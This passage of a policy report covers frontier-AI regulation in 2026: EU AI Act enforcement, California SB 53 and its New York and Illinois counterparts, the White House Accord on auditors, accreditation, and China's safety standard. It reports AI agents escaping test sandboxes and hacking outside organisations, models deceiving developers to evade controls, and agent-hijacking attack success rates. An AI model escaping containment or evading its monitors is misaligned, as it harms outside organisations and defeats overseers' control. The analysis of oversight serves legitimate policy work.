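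A panel of 60 independent experts helps the Office. Its lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, who specialises in verifying AI systems at the University of Oxford. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announces a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which restores a little of what the code lost. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Torchio and Goodger compared the Office unfavourably with Britain's AI Security Institute, which had 250 employees in 2025 although it had no law to enforce.

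The Commission used the new powers within weeks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission required leading developers to provide information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The request was urgent because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic had also disclosed that Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

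Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews). On 9 October, the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss models escaping control. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the panel that the first requests covered external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether developers run models in environments the models can't escape.

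On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the case as a test of whether the law extends to models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers conclude that the incidents fall outside it. However, Article 55 requires companies to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its release. People familiar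 with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

The code is clearer than the Act on this point. It requires signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to assess risks throughout development, sandbox models to reduce the risk of escape and report serious cyber breaches within five days. But the AI Office can fine a company only for breaking the Act. If the Act's research exemption protects the two companies, the code's commitments on testing are no more enforceable than the pledges made at the Seoul summit.

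### A European rule or an international draft?

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the safety chapter may indicate which norms will shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide. The safety institutes' guidance already refers evaluators to Appendix 3, and the Future of Life Institute used it to judge Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, none of which signed the code. Several of the leading American developers did sign, and a company that has built a rigorous testing process for Europe has little reason to run a weaker one elsewhere. International approaches also influence the code, since the Act required the drafters to take them into account and the code lets companies rely on international standards that cover the same ground.

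The code is arguably regional policy, because it explains how to comply with one region's law. Its definition of systemic risk refers to effects on the EU market, its reports go to an EU office, and the Commission chose its authors. It would probably fail the WTO's openness test for an international standard, because other countries had no formal say in it. Chinese developers did not take part, and the US government lobbied against it. The US government would find it easier to support INCITS 594, the American project on frontier risks, than the code if both reached ISO and IEC.

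The first argument is convincing for parts of the code. A committee in Geneva could adopt the definitions of validity, the conditions for outside evaluators and the description of a ten-person hacking team almost unchanged. It could also keep the deadlines for reporting incidents and change only who receives the reports. But the code sets no risk thresholds to copy, so the committee would face the same disagreement that stopped the ministers after Seoul.

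## State laws in the United States that enforce companies' own safety frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes it illegal for a company to break its own safety framework. It leaves most of the framework's contents to the company, whereas the EU's code describes in detail what a framework must contain. SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy most of its wording.

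### How SB 53 works

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 is much milder, and amendments made to meet objections weakened it further. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that these changes dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

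The main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of models used only inside the company.

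If a company's framework promises to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, the company violates SB 53 by skipping that test, even though the law itself doesn't require it.

The act specifies how severe a harm companies' frameworks must address, but it sets no limit on a model's capability or risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed by a model without human oversight, or a model that evades control. OpenAI's own definition of severe harm sets both figures far higher, so it is too narrow to cover all the harms the act includes. Each company still decides how likely such a disaster must be before it acts.

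A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the act. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

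### The clause on standards

The first of the ten subjects is how the company approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. The act does not define these terms or name any standard.

As worded, the clause requires developers to describe their approach to standards, not to adopt any. The Assembly committee's analysis supports this reading, since it says that developers simply have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A summary by the law firm Steptoe, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, is stricter, advising companies to bring their frameworks into line with global standards and best practices or report publicly where they fall short. That would be a sensible rule, but the clause doesn't contain it, and nothing obliges a company to list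 the standards it rejected.

A standard can still become binding if a company commits to it in its framework, because the company has a duty to comply with that framework. If a company writes that it follows NIST's guidance on automated tests and then ignores part of it, the attorney general can seek a penalty. A competitor that cites no standard avoids this risk. Texas gives companies a defence for following NIST's risk framework, but SB 53 does not offer a similar benefit, so a cautious lawyer might prefer to write that the company "considers" standards rather than that it follows them.

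Companies also have few standards to cite on severe risks, though INCITS 594, the American project on frontier risk management, could give them one. Once it is finished, a developer would find it awkward to explain why it ignored a national standard on the subject when writing its framework.

Two other provisions refer to outside texts. The state must review every year who the act covers, taking account of international standards (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). The Office of Emergency Services may recognise a federal law or guidance document on incident reporting as equivalent to California's rules. A company that follows the recognised document then counts as complying with those rules, much as a company in the EU benefits from following a harmonised standard.

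### Three laws compared

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting are the main elements of all three state laws. The table draws on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The information on Illinois penalties comes from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

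| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same limits, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same limits |
| Framework duty | Publish and follow a framework that describes ten subjects | Same subjects, described "in detail" | Same subjects as California |
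| Incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours, on the same basis |
| Audit | None | None | Independent, every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |

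A summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2026) gives the 2028 date only for the Illinois audits, but the act also applies that date to the framework duty.

New York's law was originally much tougher. The governor signed a first version on 19 December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports. It also barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, but the final text dropped that ban.

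New York has one advantage over California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, can write rules and add reporting requirements without new legislation.

### What an Illinois auditor measures

From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the Illinois act's section on frameworks and public reports. That section requires the company to follow its own framework, so the auditor checks the company against a short list of legal duties and whatever the company has promised. Neither includes a limit on how dangerous a model may be. Incident reporting falls under a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company met the 72-hour reporting deadline.

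The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The act gives the auditor access to unredacted documents but lets the company restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises.

The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy. The act also guarantees state officials only a redacted version, which makes it harder for them to tell a careful audit from a lenient one.

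Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the act doesn't identify these. Financial auditors have detailed standards for deciding how much evidence is enough. There is no agreed equivalent for checking whether a laboratory tested a model as thoroughly as it promised.

### A threshold changed two days before release

Suppose a company commits in its framework not to release any model that solves more than 30% of a set of hacking tasks until outside experts have tried and failed to break the model's safeguards. A new model solves 40%. On 1 March 2028 the company raises the threshold to 50%, and on 3 March it releases the model without the outside test.

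None of the three laws forbids the change. The company has until 31 March, four weeks after the release, to publish the new framework and a justification. The laws don't define an adequate justification, so "our competitors have released similar models" might be enough if it is true. The summary of test results is due on the day of release, but it doesn't have to give the exact score.

The company could still break the law in how it makes the change. If it releases the model before rewriting the framework, it violates the framework that applies on the day of release. If it gives a false reason for the change, it may mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. If its website still shows the 30% figure on 3 March, an attorney general could argue that a company has to follow the version it has published, but no court has ruled on this.

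For any of these violations, California could seek up to $1 million. New York and Illinois could each seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. New York's new office could also write a rule requiring companies to submit framework changes. In Illinois, the auditor could compare the date of the test result with the date of the change, but if the company had published everything on time, the auditor could correctly report that it had complied. Neither the California act nor the New York act lets the state stop the release.

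Real companies have made similar changes. Had SB 53 been in force when xAI removed its thresholds in August 2025, xAI would have had to publish a justification. Anthropic gave a long explanation on the day it dropped its promise to pause, and the law's rule on changes requires no more than that.

### Would companies promise less?

If a law penalizes companies only for breaking their own promises, they have a reason to keep those promises vague. A promise to withhold any model that scores above 30% on a test is much easier to prove broken than a promise to take "appropriate measures". Most of the frameworks that SaferAI graded in 2025 were already vague about thresholds. A company could also keep its legal framework minimal and put its more ambitious promises in a separate, voluntary policy.

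This tactic has limits. A company can't leave out any of the ten subjects, and New York requires detail. A separate policy might count as a framework, because the acts define a framework broadly as documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The ban on misleading statements also applies to any document. Companies that signed the EU code have to set measurable tiers anyway, although they don't have to publish them in full.

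The $1 million penalty is probably too small to give companies much reason either to water down their frameworks or to obey them. It is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company required to have a framework. Public embarrassment is likely to matter more, and it too falls hardest on companies that made precise promises. The objection is therefore most convincing for numerical thresholds, which outsiders need most in order to check a company's conduct.

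In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that a federal law let agencies start a formal process to set standards and then hold companies to them. Minimum safety measures would then no longer depend on what each company chose to write in its own framework.

Supporters of SB 53 reply that legislators don't yet know enough to set such rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policies. Companies design their own safety practices, and the state checks what they claim. The report acknowledges that California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and needs better ways to evaluate companies' claims. Its contributors know the subject from different perspectives, and one has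 since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI. The report's argument is reasonable for a first law, but it depends on the legislature using the evidence.

### Fifty regimes or one

Companies also object that they may have to follow different rules in every state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Skadden, describes an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. DLA Piper, by contrast, says three large states have very similar transparency laws, which together arguably amount to a national standard in practice.

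DLA Piper's view fits the current texts better. The three acts define catastrophic risk in almost identical words, and one framework could satisfy all of them. A company that reports incidents within 72 hours also meets California's deadline. The laws also affect few companies so far. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* estimates that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The patchwork would become a serious problem if states set conflicting safety levels.

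The federal government has opposed state AI laws. IAPP describes a White House order meant to limit them through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* nevertheless identifies an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three enacted laws.

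Illinois has prepared for a federal replacement. A company that follows a recognised federal document can count as complying with the whole state act, but only if that document also requires independent audits. Supporters of stricter rules worry that if Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, the weaknesses that ARI criticises would apply nationwide.

### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, California had announced no penalty under SB 53. The state has not yet released official figures. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual anonymised report on incidents, and the attorney general must produce one on whistleblower complaints.

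The most direct allegation of a breach comes from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. If OpenAI's framework contains that commitment, SB 53 was written to punish this kind of failure.

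In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. Three of the law's four types of critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. In 2025, legislators had narrowed parts of the definition of a critical incident to cover only incidents that cause actual harm.

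California Attorney General Rob Bonta turned to older laws instead. In September, his office announced a subpoena to OpenAI and said it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November, Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

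The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI for weeks missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Unfair competition law can also cover violations of other statutes, so the omission doesn't rule out an argument based on SB 53. The older laws let the state ask a court to order changes in how OpenAI operates, whereas SB 53 allows only a fine.

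California legislators introduced several bills on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports AB 1 as a way to bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes a proposal to place independent auditors inside AI companies. SB 27, from Senator Josh Becker, would limit the computing power companies can use for AI research and could cap advances in capability. This appears to be the bill covered in CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026), which reports that Bonta helped introduce "speed limits" for AI. The state would set and adjust the limits under SB 27, while SB 53 leaves that decision to each company.

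## The White House Accord of 2026 and the auditors it calls for

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They promised President Trump that their companies would hire outside auditors by 31 December. Illinois will require large AI developers to do so from 2028. The commitment is better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred term for AI. All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, as had Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign the Accord.

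### Four layers of control

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the Accord as a deliberately light-touch pact that fits on one page. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports most of its wording. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also have to stop the model from hacking into other systems.
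2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write updated safety standards, and accepted that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Accord contains no pledge to set risk thresholds or to withhold a model that crosses one. The auditor checks that controls work "as intended", but each company decides what its controls are meant to do.

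Large American companies check their accounts in much the same way. Managers run financial controls, internal auditors test them, an outside accounting firm gives an opinion, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Enron had all four when it collapsed in 2001. The year before, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron, which gave it a strong reason to keep the client happy. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The act also created a board to register accounting firms, set auditing standards and inspect their work. The Accord has no equivalent of that board or those rules.

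### Who writes the minimum standards

The Accord originally had no deadlines. The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed deadlines with the companies on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The list includes SpaceX in place of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
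|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timeline for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aimed to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The companies will write the minimum standards themselves. The White House statement, as quoted in the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post), calls them "minimum internal standards" and gives no drafting role to NIST or its AI centre, CAISI. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies will communicate with the task force through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum could draft one set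 of standards for all six companies, but each company could also keep its promise by writing its own.

The order of the deadlines is odd. Each company hires its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor will presumably use. The board committee may meet to review compliance on the day the standards are due. The audit itself has no deadline.

The content of the standards matters more than the dates. Suppose a company runs a million AI agents a day on its own computers, and one in 100,000, or ten a day, tries to enter a system it isn't authorized to use. Monitoring software that catches 90% of these attempts misses about one a day, while software that catches 99% misses about one every ten days. Either would satisfy a standard that requires the company to "monitor agent activity".

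An auditor could check a numerical standard by planting fake break-in attempts and counting how many the software catches. If it catches all of 30, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that it catches more than about 90% of attempts like these. To support a claim of 99% at the same confidence, it would have to catch all of about 300. A standard could easily set both the detection rate and the number of planted attempts, and whether the January documents do so would be a good first test of whether they are serious.

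The government's own plans are less specific. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Its chair, the intelligence director Jay Clayton, and the national cyber director run a working group on the Accord. Another member is building a system for companies to warn the government of hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force's first official meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

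### What a broken promise could cost

Nobody announced a way to enforce the Accord, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which may be the most relevant because it can act against companies that deceive their customers. A clear case would be a company that advertised an outside audit but never commissioned one.

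The four layers can also become enforceable through state law. If a company writes them into the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, it has to follow them or risk a penalty.

The board committee could also have legal consequences. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, over a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no committee responsible for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. Courts rarely hold directors liable for poor oversight, but an AI company's directors would find it harder to defend themselves if they had ignored an auditor's written warning. The committee may be the most useful part of the Accord, because it puts warnings before people who can stop a release and could be held personally liable for ignoring them.

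### How NIST guidance gains weight

NIST is a measurement agency and does not regulate AI companies. Its documents gain force when a government body with more authority refers to them, as Texas did in its AI law.

NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 as voluntary guidance. Three years later, a presidential order required federal agencies to use it. A separate NIST document from 2015, SP 800-171, lists security requirements for companies that handle sensitive government information. The Defense Department wrote it into contracts and gave suppliers until the end of 2017 to comply.

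At first, the suppliers mostly assessed themselves. The department came to doubt those assessments and created a certification programme. It began introducing the programme in phases in November 2025, with most outside assessments due to start a year later. Assessors check 110 requirements and calculate a score, and the firms that employ them need accreditation. It took about ten years to get from published text to outside assessment, even though security experts already broadly agreed on what a well-protected network looks like.

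The government could do the same for AI by refusing to buy models from a developer without a satisfactory audit. It would first need requirements as specific as those in SP 800-171.

### CAISI and the draft on benchmark tests

CAISI is the most likely source of such a text. Under the mandate the Commerce Department set out in June 2025, it is the industry's main contact in government for testing and writes voluntary guidelines with the rest of NIST. It also evaluates models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, assesses foreign systems, and represents American interests abroad against what the department considers burdensome regulation.

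In January 2026 NIST published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models, and took public comments until the end of March. The Network's guidance for evaluators, published in July, closely follows the draft, which divides testing into three stages. Evaluators first define what they want to find out and choose a benchmark to match. They then design the test, write the code and run it. Finally, they analyse the results, share enough detail for others to understand the test, and claim only what the evidence supports.

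The last stage would be especially useful to an auditor. Suppose a company says a new safety filter raised its model's score from 60% to 66% on 200 questions. If each run used a different sample of questions, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from about −3 to +15 percentage points. The filter could have helped a lot or done nothing, so an auditor who followed the draft would not let the company call the result a proven improvement.

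Like the Network's guidance, the draft doesn't cover attacks on a model's safeguards or set a passing score. An auditor could use it to judge how well a company ran one kind of test, which is only part of what the Accord covers.

CAISI has experience with the harder kinds of test. Its predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In 2025 CAISI found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a known method of hijacking agents could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

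That is a good argument for giving outsiders access, but access alone proves little. If a company announces only that the government examined its model for two weeks, the public doesn't learn what the examiners tried, what they found or whether the company fixed it.

A similar problem affects the wider review programme that Trump ordered in June 2026. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), companies can give national security agencies early access to their models that are most capable of cyberattack, but the agencies can't approve or block a launch. The government agreed a framework for these reviews with leading developers in August and kept it private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about this. In September, a coalition asked Trump to release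 the framework in a letter published by ARI (2026). The need to keep some details of weapons tests secret doesn't explain why a company can't read the general rules for a review it may want to join.

CAISI is also working on agents, which caused the incidents that led to the Accord. In January 2025 its predecessor tested how easily planted instructions could hijack an agent built on one of Anthropic's models. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, and new attacks written for that model worked 81% of the time. An auditor who relied on the older attacks would have reported that the agent was fairly secure. CAISI asked the public for advice on agent security in January 2026 and started an AI Agent Standards Initiative the next month. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols for connecting agents, and research on security and on how an agent proves its identity.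 Most of this work will help auditors only once it produces test methods.

### What accreditors need

Nobody needs permission to call themselves an AI auditor. In the opinion piece *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), the head of an assessment firm, calls the Accord's audit promise a giant loophole and asks who audits the AI auditors. Other industries deal with this through accreditation. American accreditors include the ANSI National Accreditation Board and a programme run by NIST.

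The requirements depend on what the auditor does.

| Type of body | Standard | What it does | What exists for frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | Measures a product by a stated method | Draft methods for benchmarks; no agreed method for testing severe risks |
| Inspection body | ISO/IEC 17020 | Examines a product or process and judges it against stated requirements | Companies' own control standards, due by 31 January |
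| Certifier | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 for AI | Audits an organisation's management system and issues a certificate | ISO/IEC 42001, which covers procedures and not a model's danger |

A laboratory has to show that its staff are competent, that its methods measure what they are supposed to, and that it knows how large its errors are. It also has to compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can. Organisers often score a laboratory by dividing its result's distance from the reference value by an agreed standard deviation. A score of 2 or less is acceptable, and a score of 3 or more calls for an investigation.

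The safety institutes' first joint test shows how this could work for AI. The American and British institutes scored the same model at 96.4% and 94.8% on school maths, an average of 95.6%, while Singapore first got 89.9%. If the organisers had allowed a standard deviation of one point, Singapore's first result would have been 5.7 deviations below that average, and its corrected score of 96.2% would have been well within the limit. Three laboratories are too few for a real scheme, but an accreditor could run this kind of comparison now for automated tests. It would be much harder for tests that attack a model's safeguards, because the results depend on how inventive the testers are.

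Inspection leaves more room for professional judgement, so it probably best matches the Accord's third layer. An inspector could read a company's control standards, interview the safety team, plant fake incidents and report which requirements the company had failed to meet. The accreditor would check the inspector's training, experience and independence. But if each company writes its own requirements, inspectors could correctly report that every company met its standards, even though those standards differed.

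Certification is the easiest option to buy today. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets requirements for certifiers of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds what they need to know about AI. A company could hire a firm that already certifies against ISO/IEC 42001 and truthfully say that an accredited auditor had examined its AI management, even though such an audit doesn't test the model.

NIST's accreditation programme offers a better model. It accredits laboratories that test encryption products against a federal standard, and federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data have to use products that pass. The scheme works because the laboratories have a detailed standard to test against and the government is a large customer. The government already has the buying power to do the same for frontier models, but it lacks a detailed standard for testing them.

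### Choosing and paying the auditor

The Accord requires an "independent" auditor but, as reported, doesn't define the word. The company picks and pays the auditor and controls access to the model. An auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the contract, and a specialist testing group that loses access to the most advanced models may have little left to test. ISO/IEC 17021-1 addresses one conflict of interest by barring a certifier from auditing a management system for at least two years after advising on it. The companies could adopt that rule in January. They could also let the board committee choose the auditor, as Sarbanes-Oxley requires for financial audits at listed companies, or pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors.

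Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a technology auditor, argues that a credible market also protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. This is convincing because customers can't easily tell a careful audit from a cheap one, and the company being audited may prefer the cheap one. The commentary and Desai's article both come from people whose firms would benefit from stricter rules, and Desai's firm sells the accredited services the article discusses.

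Strict accreditation could also exclude groups such as a 20-person research team that is excellent at breaking a model's safeguards but has none of the required paperwork. A large certification firm knows how to sample records and document findings, but may employ nobody who can break those safeguards. A sensible rule would let the two work together, with the accredited firm responsible for the audit process and the research team for attacking the model.

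A more serious objection is that a full audit report could reveal how to get around a model's biological safeguards or where a company's network is weak. But the Accord's stated aim is to give customers and the public confidence, and according to Webindia123, the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board. The companies could publish the auditor's name, the scope of the work, the standard used and the number of serious problems still unresolved, none of which would help an attacker.

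Cost is a weak objection for these six companies. A team of 20 specialists at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, a negligible amount for Google. A start-up with $20 million in revenue couldn't afford it, so a law that applied to everyone would need a size threshold, like those in the state laws. Time is a bigger constraint, because developers release new models so often that an annual audit would usually describe one the company had already replaced. Auditors can keep up better if they examine the company's controls throughout the year and test particular models when a release looks risky.

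### Voluntary standards or new institutions

The administration defends this approach mainly by arguing that AI moves too quickly for government rules and that companies understand it best. Trump told reporters that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into models because they are so complex. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the Accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

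Abroad, the administration presents AI governance as a choice between national control and foreign bureaucracy. The White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to Common Dreams. He argued that AI can't lead to a better future under "bureaucracies and centralized control". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) offers allies American technology as a way to achieve "real AI sovereignty". Kratsios favours regulating AI by sector, with a health regulator handling medical AI, for example, according to MeriTalk. The United States also did not join the Paris text of November 2026.

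The administration opposes institutions that could tell companies what to do, but it accepts international texts that companies can choose to follow. CAISI takes part in the Network and wants American companies to lead on agent standards in international bodies, and an American organisation runs the secretariat of SC 42. In 2026 all the G20 members, including China, endorsed a non-binding, US-backed text that advises governments against creating new AI regulators.

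Its argument about speed is somewhat persuasive. SC 42 spent more than four years on one part of its AI testing series, while the six companies agreed to four layers of control in a single day. But they agreed so quickly partly because they left out the difficult parts. Seven companies made similar pledges to the White House in 2023, and O'Brien and Miller reported then that some of the pledges called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The companies now have a date for hiring an auditor, but the other details are still missing.

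Critics also argue that companies in a race can't be relied on to restrain themselves. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wants "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race, because the public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions. This is the strongest argument against relying on the Accord, since an auditor who tells a board that its controls are failing can't make a competitor wait while the company repairs them.

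A federal law could do that, and some signatories seem open to one. Both Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start". But Trump still opposes federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made the House task force's earlier proposals obsolete and that consensus in Congress was "elusive".

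## China's AI standards and its own international channels

The companies that signed the White House Accord are writing the standards their own auditors will use. In China, a national committee has already written a standard with pass marks for chatbots and similar services. Companies must register these services before offering them to the Chinese public, and the standard supports that process.

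### A recommended standard with a regulator behind it

Companies in China must follow national standards with the prefix GB, such as GB 45438-2025 on labelling AI-generated content. Standards with the prefix GB/T are recommended, including GB/T 45654-2025, the main safety standard for generative AI services.

The standard gets its force from a 2023 regulation, the Interim Measures. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The regulation sets broad goals, such as upholding core socialist values and avoiding discrimination, and the standard supplies figures to test against. A company that ignored those figures would presumably have to show the regulator in some other way that it meets the goals, much as a company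 in the EU does if it ignores a harmonised standard.

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, developed the text from a February 2024 technical document. The government issued the final version on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists the 41 organisations that drafted the standard, including universities, a research institute of the police ministry, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. The standard also names the main individual drafters, whereas the European committee behind EN 18286 keeps its experts' affiliations private.

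### The pass marks

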